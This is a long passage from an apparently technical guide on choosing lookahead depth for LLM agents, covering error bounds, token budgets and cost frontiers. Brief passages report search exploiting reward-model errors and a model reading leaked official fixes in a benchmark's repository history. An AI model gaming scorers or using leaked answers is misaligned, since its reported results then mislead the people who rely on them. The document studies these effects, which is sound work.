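2/(1 − γ^h) · [ C + ε_p/2 + γ^h · ε_v ],

C = ε_m · [ R_max · Σ t·γ^t + h·γ^h·V_max ], summed over t = 0 to h − 1.

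Here ε_m is the world model's largest error in one step, ε_v is the scorer's largest error, and ε_p is how far the search falls short of the best simulated plan. The discount γ is below 1, and V_max is the highest value the scorer can give. As depth increases, γ^h shrinks the scorer's error while C grows. Sikchi and colleagues conclude that lookahead is worthwhile when the scorer's errors outweigh the world model's.

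It is tempting to conclude that some middle depth must be best, but this depends on the rewards. If every step can pay R_max, the natural limit for V_max is R_max/(1 − γ), and the expression for C simplifies to

C = ε_m · γ · R_max · (1 − γ^h)/(1 − γ)².

The factor (1 − γ^h) then cancels with the one in front of the brackets, so the world model's error contributes the same amount at every depth. The bound keeps improving with depth unless the search gets worse.

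Many agent tasks instead give a single reward of 1 for success, so R_max and V_max are both 1. The world model's contribution then grows with depth. With γ = 0.9 and a perfect search, the bound is lowest at depth 1 if the scorer's error equals the world model's, and at depth 4 if the scorer's error is ten times as large. These are worst-case limits, and actual accuracy may peak at a different depth. But they suggest that a better scorer can reduce the best depth, while a better world model can increase it.

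### Too little data or too few rollouts

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues attribute the harm from long planning to overfitting, which means fitting accidents in the data (*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, 2015). They generated 1,000 random decision problems with 10 states and two actions, and estimated a model of each from 5 to 50 short recorded runs. They planned with different discounts, where a lower discount means a shorter horizon, and tested every plan in the true problem with a discount of 0.99.

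As the planning discount increased, the loss fell and then rose. On average, the best discount was well below 0.99 for every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased. With a discount of zero, the agent takes the highest immediate reward, so errors in predicting the next state don't affect its choice. As the horizon gets longer, more plans can look best under some version of the model, and the agent is more likely to choose one that looks good only because of an error.

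They also found that searching too deep can hurt even when the simulator is accurate. They ran a Monte Carlo tree search on RockSample, a standard problem in which a robot decides which rocks to examine and collect. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs per decision, a middle depth always did best, and the best depth increased with the number of runs. Deeper searches spread the same number of runs over many more possible futures.

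An LLM agent that runs one rollout per candidate could have the same problem. The longer the rollout, the more its score depends on chance events and on which later steps the model happened to sample. If accuracy falls with depth even in the real environment, the builder should try several rollouts per candidate at the deeper setting before concluding that the scorer is at fault. If that removes the decline, the builder can then decide whether the improvement justifies the extra tokens.

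### A toy model of the best depth

A middle depth can work best. Suppose, for example, that a rollout of depth k reaches the important consequence with probability 1 − 0.5^k, and that the simulation is still right at that point with probability 0.9^k. The rollout helps only if both happen.

| Depth | Consequence is visible | Simulation is still right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 90.0% | 45.0% |
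| 2 | 75.0% | 81.0% | 60.8% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 72.9% | 63.8% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 65.6% | 61.5% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 59.0% | 57.2% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 53.1% | 52.3% |

The best depth is 3, but depths 2 and 4 are within about three points of it. A sweep on a few hundred tasks could easily rank the three in the wrong order.

A more accurate simulator raises the best depth by only a few steps. If each simulated step is right 80% of the time, the best depth is 2. At 95% it is 4, and at 99% it is 6. The increase is small because the consequence is almost always visible by depth 6. If consequences usually come later, so that the chance of seeing them by depth k is 1 − 0.8^k, the best depth at 90% accuracy is 5 instead of 3.

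The model assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, but GPT-5.2's error rate varied between steps in the checkers puzzle. It also assumes that a wrong simulation is useless but not harmful. In practice, an error that affects all candidates equally may not change the agent's choice, but an error that favours a bad candidate can make the agent do worse than it would have without a rollout.

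### When search finds the scorer's mistakes

An agent that picks the option with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose all the options are equally good and the scorer's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score among 4 options is too high by about 1.0σ, among 16 by 1.8σ, and among 64 by 2.3σ.

A search that branches four ways at every simulated step compares 4, 16 and 64 endings at depths 0, 1 and 2, so the score of the ending it chooses becomes less reliable as it goes deeper. With one plain rollout per candidate, the agent compares four endings at any depth, so extra depth doesn't make this problem worse. It can still lead to states unlike any in the scorer's training data.

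Search against a process reward model on competition mathematics has produced solutions that scored well without being good mathematics. Some ended in repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others were only one or two steps long. A larger search budget made beam search less accurate on easy problems, where the reward model was probably already right most of the time. The extra search probably found mostly solutions with features that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

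Deeper search can also hurt game-playing programs. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently showed that it can make decisions worse in some games, an effect known as game-tree pathology. Suppose a game has two moves in every position, and 61.8% of positions at every level of the tree are wins for the player to move, independently of their neighbours. If the scorer misjudges 10% of positions, a search one move deep misjudges 11.7%, two moves deep 14.1%, and three moves deep 16.0%.

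Chess programs mostly avoid this because neighbouring positions resemble each other. The calculation also assumes that the scorer is no more accurate on later positions than on earlier ones. An LLM agent usually has no opponent, but looking deeper is likewise more promising if its scorer is more accurate on later states, for instance because a half-finished program is harder to assess than one that runs.

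Even a real test can mislead if it sometimes accepts wrong work. Suppose an agent generates solutions until one passes. If a share p of the solutions is correct, and the test accepts correct ones with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, the chance that the accepted solution is correct is

p·t / [ p·t + (1 − p)·f ].

With t = 95% and f = 5%, a solution that passes the test has a 97% chance of being correct if 60% of all solutions are correct, but only a 50% chance if 5% are. More attempts make it more likely that some solution passes, but they don't make a passing solution more likely to be correct. The test is therefore least trustworthy on hard problems, where an agent is most likely to keep searching.

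Agreement among several answers can fail in the same way. In the checkers puzzle, the models sometimes repeated the same mistake so consistently that more votes for the next step couldn't correct it. With 17 checkers per side, GPT-5.2's answers were unanimously wrong so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of initial answers to 70 to get enough disagreement. LEAD then solved 80% of the puzzles, but its average token use per solution rose from 8.9 million with 16 checkers per side to 43.5 million with 17.

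A search can also exploit errors in the world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planners that give high values to plans that could never succeed in reality, a failure known as "hallucinating value". For example, an agent might prefer a shop because its world model predicted a discount that doesn't exist. The scorer's high rating would be correct if the discount were real, so a builder should check the simulator before replacing the scorer.

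A test of the scorer itself uses real futures and compares the average score of the chosen candidates with the share of tasks the agent solves. If the scores are meant to be chances of success, and a deeper search raises their average from 0.70 to 0.85 while the agent still solves 60% of tasks, the higher scores don't reflect better performance. If the scores have no such meaning, as with a model's confidence in its own text, a second scorer can grade the chosen candidates without taking part in the choice. A growing gap between the two scorers' grades is a warning sign, though this check can miss errors that both share.

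Reading the twenty or so highest-scoring failures also helps. Repetition, missing steps and invented facts are easy to spot, and each suggests a specific correction to the scorer or the world model. The builder can also replace the score with a real test where possible, or narrow the search so that the scorer has fewer chances to be wrong.

### From symptom to remedy

More than one of these problems can affect the same agent, so it makes sense to rerun the sweep after each correction.

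| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choices hardly change with depth, even with real futures | Little is left to see | Keep the shallower depth |
| Accuracy rises with real futures but falls with predicted ones | Simulation errors | Train or correct the world model, use larger simulated steps, or reduce the depth |
| Accuracy falls with real futures, but more rollouts per candidate restore it | Too few rollouts | Run more rollouts, or reduce the depth |
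| Scores rise with depth but success doesn't, even with real futures | The search exploits the scorer's errors | Use a better scorer or a real test, or narrow the search |
| Hard steps improve while easy steps get worse | Lookahead helps only some decisions | Look ahead only where quick answers disagree |
| Swapping rollouts between candidates makes no difference | The scorer ignores the rollouts | Change the scorer's prompt or formula before testing more depths |

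## Compare lookahead with other uses of the same tokens

Even if accuracy keeps rising with depth, rollouts may not be the best use of the tokens. An agent at depth 4 uses many times more tokens than a single pass, and most sensible ways of using that many tokens would raise accuracy. The builder could instead have the agent attempt the whole task several times, compare more candidates at each step, or reason for longer, or could pay for a stronger model. A budget-matched comparison gives each option the same budget of tokens, computation or money.

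### What else the tokens could buy

The table shows how many complete attempts would require the same number of written steps as lookahead at each depth. It uses the six-step task from the cost calculations, with four candidates and one rollout per candidate.

| Depth | Steps written | Complete attempts for the same steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 4 |
| 1 | 44 | 7 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 |
| 3 | 72 | 12 |
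| 4 | 80 | 13 |

To be the better use of tokens, going from depth 0 to depth 1 has to help more than three extra attempts would, while going from depth 3 to depth 4 only has to help more than about one extra attempt would.

How much extra attempts help depends on how the agent picks the best one. If a test can recognise a correct result, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

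1 − (1 − p)^N.

If attempts are independent and each has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 13 succeeds is 94.5%, but it falls to 12.2% if each has a 1% chance. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that once repeated sampling has solved the easy problems, solving each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation.

Without a test, the agent can take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority of 13 independent answers is right 77% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 23% of the time.

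Despite these limits, repeated sampling is hard to beat. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compares seven strategies, including Tree of Thoughts, and finds self-consistency very competitive after accounting for computation. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which tests models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, repeated sampling also beats two methods in which a model criticises its own work, using the same number of tokens.

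Papers on lookahead often don't compare it with sampling complete answers and choosing among them. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, φ-Decoding used 48 times the computation of a single pass. Xu and colleagues compared it with other search methods at several budgets, and it reached about 57% average accuracy with less than a sixth of the computation that the next-best method needed. But none of those methods simply sampled 48 complete answers and took a vote. Ma and colleagues did compare lookahead with ranking complete answers in their test with the Math-Shepherd reward model, and lookahead was only 2.0 points more accurate.

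### The case against lookahead

The best-known budget-matched test of lookahead is by Snell, Lee and colleagues, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024). They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 model on 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They trained a process reward model and used it in three ways.

- **Best-of-N** samples N complete solutions, adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer, and picks the answer with the highest total.
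- **Beam search** samples N first steps, keeps the best-scoring N/M, samples M next steps from each, and repeats until it has N complete solutions. They set M to 4 or to √N.
- **Lookahead search** is the same beam search, except that the model first continues each candidate for up to k more steps. The reward model's score at the end of this rollout then becomes the candidate's score.

They tested k = 3 with both beam settings and k = 1 with one. To equalise the budgets, they counted a lookahead search with N beams as N(k + 1) solutions. With a budget of 256 solutions, lookahead at depth 3 could therefore keep only 64 beams, while best-of-N could sample all 256.

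Beam search did best at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell below best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worse than both at the same budget.

Snell and colleagues give two possible explanations. The rollouts may have been useful but used too many tokens, in which case rollouts that use fewer tokens would help. Or the stronger search may have exploited the reward model's mistakes, in which case lookahead could do harm even if the rollouts used no tokens. A builder can tell these apart by plotting accuracy against the number of beams as well as against tokens. If lookahead is more accurate with equal beams but less accurate with equal tokens, the problem is how many tokens the rollouts use.

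*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) left out lookahead search and Monte Carlo tree search because Snell and colleagues had found lookahead inefficient. Its omission of lookahead is therefore not additional evidence against the method.

Their results for the other methods do show that a ranking found with one model and one reward model may well not hold for another pair. Best-of-N usually won with two families of reward models, while methods that chose step by step won with two others. Choosing step by step also worked better for small models, and best-of-N worked better for large ones.

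### Is the charge fair?

N(k + 1) overestimates the number of complete solutions equivalent to lookahead, because it includes k steps for every rollout, and rollouts stop when the solution ends. In the six-step task, with four candidates at depth 3, the model writes 72 steps, or 12 complete attempts. The formula gives 96 steps, or 16 attempts.

Reusing rollouts would further reduce the number of tokens generated. In Snell and colleagues' experiment, each rollout always took the model's most likely next token, so the winning candidate's rollout already contains the most likely next step. If the search keeps that step as one of its next four candidates, most of that candidate's rollout is already written too. The total then falls to 60 steps, or 10 attempts. Rollouts that reach the end are also finished solutions, so the search could count them in the final vote without generating more tokens.

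In this short task, the rule would therefore overestimate the token use of an efficient design by 60%, which could easily change a close ranking. In a 50-step task, stopping at the end saves very little, and only reuse would make much difference.

The rule also leaves out the text that the model rereads during lookahead and the time that the user waits. At depth 3, the six-step task takes 18 steps, one after another, while any number of complete attempts can run in parallel in the time it takes to run six steps.

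A more important objection is that the reward model, even at depth 0, was already estimating how well the language model would do from the current step. Snell and colleagues trained it by running many continuations from each step and recording how often they ended correctly. A short rollout could add little to such a scorer, so the result is weaker evidence about agents whose scorers judge only the current step.

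### The case for lookahead

Wang and colleagues found the opposite ranking when agents answered questions by following links through a database. The table gives accuracy on three sets of questions, averaged over four language models and two agent designs.

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| Shallow lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
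| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% |

Shallow lookahead, which uses plain rollouts, beat beam search by about 3 points on average. FLARE, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, beat shallow lookahead by 5 to 6 points. So how the agent uses its simulations seems to matter at least as much as whether it simulates at all.

Lookahead beat beam search in 20 of the 24 combinations of model, agent design and question set. The four exceptions were all on GrailQA with the same agent design, where every model did slightly better with beam search.

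These averages don't control for token use, but Wang and colleagues also plotted accuracy against total tokens on CWQ and WebQSP. Beam search and shallow lookahead improved at first, then levelled off well below FLARE, which kept improving as the budget grew. FLARE was also more accurate at similar or smaller budgets. So when spending more tokens on plain rollouts stops improving accuracy, a different search method might still help.

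The plots don't include the option of making several complete attempts and choosing an answer by vote or with a scorer. Reading a database has no side effects, so an agent could easily restart many times. The experiment therefore shows that FLARE was a better use of tokens than beam search or shallow lookahead, but not that it was the best use.

Training the model is another option. In ALFWorld, FLARE solved 77.8% of tasks, and a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting solved 77.4% without building a search tree. Training is expensive, but a team that runs the same kind of task many thousands of times may recover the cost by using fewer tokens on each run.

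### Why the two experiments disagree

Wang and colleagues' beam search ranked paths by how good each link looked at the time, while Snell and colleagues' used a reward model trained on how solutions ended. In effect, Wang and colleagues compared lookahead with a scorer that ignored later steps, while Snell and colleagues added lookahead to a scorer that already reflected later outcomes.

The tasks also differ in how easily an agent can recover from a mistake. In the database, an agent rarely recovers from a bad link, but exact simulation can reveal the mistake before the agent commits to it. In a mathematics problem, a bad step spoils only one attempt, and another can start from the original question.

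Some agents can't start again after they act. For example, an agent that has bought a non-refundable train ticket can't make 12 more attempts and keep the best. It could repeat the task in a sandbox or a world model, but each attempt would then be a simulation with the same possible errors as a rollout. When actions are irreversible, the realistic alternatives to lookahead are more candidate actions, longer reasoning before each step, and a stronger model.

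### How accurate the scorer has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how good a scorer must be for search to be worthwhile. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries and short programs to solve school mathematics problems. In the simplest method, re-ranking, it wrote five complete programs and the scorer picked one. In tree search, it built the program one clause or line at a time. At each step, it ran rollouts that completed the partial program, and the step took the score of the best rollout as its value.

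The first experiment used simulated scorers of known accuracy. A scorer with 80% accuracy gave the right score 80% of the time and the opposite score otherwise. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when scorer accuracy was 80% or below, and began to do better at about 90%.

The threshold is probably so high because the best rollout sets the value of a step, so one scoring mistake can make a bad step look good. Suppose a bad step has five rollouts, all of which end in wrong programs. A scorer that is right 80% of the time has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of giving at least one of them a high score. That chance is still 41% at 90% accuracy and 23% at 95%. Tree search runs this risk at every step, rather than once per task as re-ranking does.

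They then tested real scorers. The table shows results on 400 questions from Spider, a set of database questions. A single pass scored 62.3% on this set. The second column shows how often the scorer preferred a correct query to a wrong one.

| Scorer | Correct choice in a pair | Re-ranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 58.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, shown the query's results | 90.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
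| CodeLlama-13B, trained as a scorer and shown the results | 88.5% | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Perfect scorer | 100% | 71.0% | 76.2% |

Running the queries improved accuracy far more than searching did. Running them helped partly because the scorers had often preferred queries that couldn't run. If an agent has access to a real test, adding that test to the scorer should usually come before adding depth.

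GPT-3.5-Turbo reached the 90% threshold, but tree search didn't beat re-ranking. The simulated scorers made random mistakes, while a real scorer tends to repeat the same ones, which a search can find and exploit. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may therefore overstate how well a scorer will guide a search. Chen and colleagues examined cases where only re-ranking got the right answer and found that scoring errors caused at least half of tree search's failures on each task.

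This comparison also did not give the methods equal budgets. On a second set of database questions, tree search with the better GPT-3.5-Turbo scorer took 263 seconds per question, compared with 18 for re-ranking. Re-ranking could have sampled many more programs in the same time.

The models are old, and current ones are probably better judges. GPT-4-Turbo already chose correctly in 93.8% of pairs on the mathematics problems, but only about 76% on the database questions. The 90% figure is specific to this search, but a builder can repeat the test on a few hundred pairs from the agent's own task before spending tokens on rollouts.

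### Models that already reason at length

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and in it they often try an approach, notice a problem and go back. This already does some of what lookahead does, without a separate scorer or a fixed depth. Adding rollouts could repeat that work, and each simulated step uses many tokens if it includes its own long chain of thought.

The one direct test is small. Xu and colleagues applied two lookahead methods to R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, a small reasoning model, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

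| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 9.17% | 37.81% |
| Predictive Decoding | 13.33% | 20.00% |
| φ-Decoding | 16.67% | 46.67% |

Both methods helped the ordinary model, but they had opposite effects on the reasoning model. With 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 points, so φ-Decoding's gain of 8.9 points, from 37.81% to 46.67%, is less than three problems. The standard error of the 46.67% score is about 9 points. A single run can't produce 37.81%, so that score is presumably an average over several runs, while 46.67% is exactly 14 problems and may come from just one run.

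Predictive Decoding's loss is larger, at more than five problems, which suggests that a method can help an ordinary model but harm a reasoning model. Its score relies on the probability of the text, which may penalise the hesitation and backtracking that make long reasoning work. The table doesn't report how much computation each method used, so we can't tell from it whether φ-Decoding was a better use of tokens than sampling the reasoning model several times.

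For current models, the simplest alternative to deeper rollouts is to raise the reasoning effort setting, which makes the model think for longer. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied this setting for eight models on four benchmarks. Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On 89 tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five at "xhigh" effort that it had failed at "high", and failed eight that it had solved at "high". Each of these tasks was run once per setting, so chance may explain many of the reversals.

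Raising reasoning effort increases cost in the same way as adding depth. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. The number of model calls nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, and each call read a longer record. Turning reasoning off didn't always save money. On terminal tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, so the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

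*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) measures tokens per solved task, including those from failed attempts. In the benchmark's "drift" condition, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure hardly changed with effort. A builder should therefore find the best effort setting at depth 0 before testing lookahead, because comparing lookahead with a weak setting would make it look better than it is.

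These experiments varied effort but didn't compare it with lookahead rollouts, so they don't show which is the better use of the same money. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) gives some evidence that longer thinking alone eventually stops helping. In that paper, simple setups reached a performance ceiling that more elaborate strategies exceeded.

The benchmark can also favour one use of tokens over another. In the original version of the software tasks, the repository's history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and in 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Lookahead could benefit from such leaks, because an agent that explores more has more chances to find the answer.

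### Planning the whole task in one call

An agent can write a single plan for the whole task and carry it out instead of simulating several futures at every step. In the six-step example, the plan takes six written steps, compared with 80 for lookahead at depth 4.

In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, whole-task planning was about as accurate overall as step-by-step planning. Across four models and five sets of questions about databases and documents, it typically used a third to half as many tokens.

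| Model and questions | Accuracy, whole task | Accuracy, step by step | Tokens, whole task | Tokens, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, KQA Pro | 90.1% | 91.2% | 22,869 | 100,816 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GrailQA | 84.5% | 69.1% | 15,297 | 52,473 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 51.7% | 61.5% | 25,301 | 34,222 |

The last two rows show some of the largest differences in each direction. Gemini's low score for step-by-step planning may be partly due to repeated tool calls. With that method, it made the same call with the same inputs more than once in 29.3% of GrailQA tasks, compared with 1.9% when it planned the whole task.

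Most of the saved tokens are input, because the step-by-step agent rereads the tool definitions and the record at every call. Caching would therefore reduce the dollar savings. Output savings were less consistent. Planning everything at once cut GPT-5-mini's output by about half or more on most question sets, but it increased GPT-4.1-mini's output.

The experiment shows that step-by-step agents, the usual baseline for lookahead, can be inefficient, though it didn't include lookahead rollouts. If a whole-task planner matches these agents with fewer tokens, a lookahead method should have to beat the planner too. The builder could also have the model write several whole plans and use the scorer to choose among them.

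This works less well when mistakes show up late. The planner in this experiment reconsidered only when a tool returned no valid result. In the train example, buying ticket A succeeds, so the agent doesn't replan until the hotel refuses the late arrival, and by then it can't get its money back.

### A stronger model

Another alternative to lookahead on a cheap model is a single pass on an expensive one. In the earlier price calculation, depth 4 with caching cost nine times as much as a single pass on the same model. If every kind of token costs an eighth as much on the cheaper model, a depth-4 run there costs about the same as one pass on the expensive model. The builder can then compare them by running both on the same tasks.

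Snell and colleagues made a similar comparison between a small model given extra computation and a model about 14 times larger, counting the computation for training as well as for use. The small model often won on problems it could already sometimes solve, but on the hardest problems the computation was better used on a larger model. The small model used search and revision methods chosen for each level of difficulty, so this result is not evidence for lookahead in particular. A builder who pays by the token doesn't pay for training separately, and should compare prices instead of computation.

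In Wang and colleagues' database tasks, LLaMA-8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with single-step choices in five of six comparisons and lost the sixth by 0.1 points. On WebQSP with one agent design, LLaMA-8B scored 90.7% and GPT-4o scored 80.1%. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the dollar costs of these pairs. GPT-4o also gained from FLARE, so a stronger model can be combined with a better search.

More complete attempts can also close the gap between weaker and stronger models. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 100 agents based on a 27-billion-parameter model on 12 long tasks whose results a program could score. Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. At equal dollar cost, the teams beat a frontier model on half of the tasks. Comparisons like this are still rare. According to *How Much Can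 Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), earlier comparisons between cheap models given extra computation and stronger models answering once covered only narrow settings and did not measure the difference in dollars across different kinds of task.

### Setting up the comparison

Comparing methods at a single token budget can give a misleading ranking. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested two tree searches with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 output tokens per problem. With Llama-8B, a Monte Carlo tree search produced any answer at all on only 26.0% of 500 mathematics problems at 3,000 tokens, compared with 68.8% at 10,000. The second search merged similar branches and found answers sooner, but it used about 2,000 tokens on average at either budget.

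The comparison should therefore cover several budgets and record the tokens that each method really used. For a method that stops early, the unused tokens could go to another complete run. A reasonable set of rivals is:

- depth 0 with more candidates;
- several complete attempts, with the same scorer or a vote, if the task can be restarted;
- a single pass with higher reasoning effort;
- one whole-task plan, revised after failures;
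- a single pass with a stronger model at the same price.

It's worth adding a version of the agent that writes something that takes less compute than a simulation. When Chen and Chen had Qwen-27B write only what each candidate action was meant to achieve, it solved 86.6% of games, compared with 81.3% without any note. With simulated outcomes it solved 90.3%, which is only five more games out of 134.

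Each method should use the scorer that suits it, as long as the other methods may use that scorer too. If lookahead uses a trained reward model while the repeated attempts are judged only by a vote, the comparison mostly measures the effect of the reward model.

The best use of tokens can change as the budget grows, so the builder should compare the gains from additional tokens as well as the overall results. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) frames this as whether a strategy still turns additional tokens into quality faster than independent attempts would. Suppose depth 1 beats seven complete attempts, but moving to depth 2 adds 1 point while three more attempts would add 2. The builder should stay at depth 1 and use the remaining tokens to run the whole depth-1 agent again, if the task allows it.

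## Choose a fixed depth from the measurements

A sweep gives the accuracy and cost of each depth. Which depth is best also depends on what a correct answer is worth and what limits the team has to respect. The choice takes five steps:

1. Plot every setting by accuracy and cost, and drop any that another setting beats on both.
2. State the objective in numbers.
3. Find the setting that does best on that objective.
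4. Check whether noise could explain the differences behind the choice.
5. Run the chosen setting on new tasks and report that result.

### Build the frontier

Suppose one agent produced these invented results on 400 tasks.

| Depth | Accuracy | Tokens per task | Tokens per correct answer | Extra tokens per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10,000 | 25,000 | – |
| 1 | 60% | 14,000 | 23,300 | 20,000 |
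| 2 | 64% | 20,000 | 31,300 | 150,000 |
| 3 | 70% | 26,000 | 37,100 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 72% | 34,000 | 47,200 | 400,000 |
| 5 | 71% | 42,000 | 59,200 | No gain |

Depth 4 is more accurate than depth 5 and uses fewer tokens, so we can rule out depth 5. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) defines one setting as dominating another if it is at least as accurate, costs no more, and is strictly better on at least one of these measures. The settings that no other setting dominates form the efficiency frontier, which here runs from depth 0 to depth 4.

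A random mixture of two settings can still beat a third. If the agent uses depth 1 on a random share p of tasks and depth 3 on the rest, it uses 14,000p + 26,000(1 − p) tokens on average and solves 60p + 70(1 − p) percent of tasks. Both numbers change linearly with p, so every mixture lies on the straight line between the two points. At p = 0.5, the agent solves 65% of tasks with 20,000 tokens, which is more than depth 2 solves with the same number of tokens. For this reason, *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) leaves any agent below such a line off the frontier.

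*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, adds the option of not running the agent, which uses no tokens and solves no tasks. Adding this option eliminates depth 0 too. Attempting 71% of the tasks at depth 1 and skipping the rest uses 10,000 tokens per task on average and solves 42.9% of them. A mixture makes sense only if the team cares about averages. If every customer expects the same service, or the agent must attempt every task, depths 0 and 2 remain options.

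Real frontiers often contain few settings. Simhadri had Gemini 2.5 Flash solve 1,015 school mathematics problems with five agent designs, three times each. None of the designs uses lookahead, but the method is the same.

| Design | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 75.7% | 3,720 | 4,914 |
| One attempt, then a review of the answer | 85.9% | 4,752 | 5,531 |
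| Up to seven attempts, with criticism after each | 84.7% | 5,676 | 6,702 |
| Vote among three attempts | 79.2% | 11,434 | 14,443 |
| Three attempts, merged by a further call | 87.7% | 13,945 | 15,909 |

The review dominates the designs in the third and fourth rows, even though the agent in the third row stopped as soon as its answer matched the answer key, which no agent could do in real use. Of the three remaining designs, the review uses about 10,000 extra tokens for each correct answer it adds to the single pass. Merging three attempts uses about 510,000 extra tokens for each correct answer it adds to the review.

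The plot should also include simple baselines. On 164 programming problems, Kapoor and colleagues compared published coding agents with an agent that retried, with slightly more random sampling, whenever its program failed the example tests. No published agent was significantly more accurate than the retrying agent, and LATS, which uses tree search, cost more than 50 times as much.

Cost errors can distort the frontier as badly as accuracy errors. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated the costs of several hundred agent runs from their token logs. One run with a published cost of $489.29 came to $41.76, apparently because someone had counted cached tokens twice. Other published costs were five times too high by current prices because the provider had since cut its rates. The costs of all settings on a plot should therefore be calculated from the same price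 list.

The choice between tokens and dollars matters most when settings use different models. On Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks by tokens but only one by dollars. Whether a lookahead agent is on the frontier could also depend on the unit if it uses a small, cheap world model for its rollouts.

### Four objectives that pick four depths

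Suppose the team can use an average of 20,000 tokens per task and wants the highest accuracy. In the invented table, the best choice is depth 2, or the mixture of depths 1 and 3 if the team is willing to mix depths. If the 20,000-token limit applies to each task instead, the team can't rely on the average, because many depth-2 tasks will exceed the limit. The team should then repeat the sweep with the limit in force, since a run that the program cuts off will usually fail.

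A team that needs at least 70% accuracy at the lowest cost would choose depth 3. But depth 3 scored exactly 70% on 400 tasks, with a standard error of 2.3 points, so its true accuracy is about as likely to be below 70% as above it. A team with a firm requirement should choose a depth that scored a few points above that requirement.

The lowest cost per correct answer is at depth 1. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define this cost for a single problem as

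cost of one attempt / probability that the attempt succeeds.

If attempts are independent, this is the average amount spent before the first success. It ignores any harm from wrong answers, so it suits an agent that can keep trying until a reliable test passes better than one that gets only one attempt.

This objective strongly favours shallow settings. An agent that already solves 60% of tasks can improve its accuracy by a factor of at most 1.67, so a deeper setting that uses more than 1.67 times the tokens cannot score better. In the table, that rules out depth 3 and beyond, even if they solved every task. Erol and colleagues found the same problem with majority voting, where taking three or four votes did not reduce the lowest available cost per correct answer on any of their six benchmarks.

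The best depth also depends on how the builder averages token use over problems. Suppose a shallow setting uses 10,000 tokens per attempt and solves two problems 90% and 10% of the time, while a deep setting uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and solves them 90% and 30% of the time. Dividing total tokens by total correct answers gives 20,000 tokens per correct answer for the shallow setting and about 33,300 for the deep one. But if the team must solve both problems and retries each until it succeeds, the shallow setting uses an average of about 55,600 tokens per problem and the deep one about 44,400. The second calculation gives more weight to hard problems, where lookahead has more room to help.

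The fourth objective is the value of the correct answers minus the price of the tokens:

net value = v · A(k) − price · C(k),

where v is the value of a correct answer. Going deeper is worthwhile while the added accuracy is worth more than the added tokens. At $5 per correct answer and $10 per million tokens, going from depth 3 to depth 4 adds $0.10 of value for $0.08 of tokens, so depth 4 wins. At $2 per correct answer, the same step adds only $0.04 of value, and depth 3 wins.

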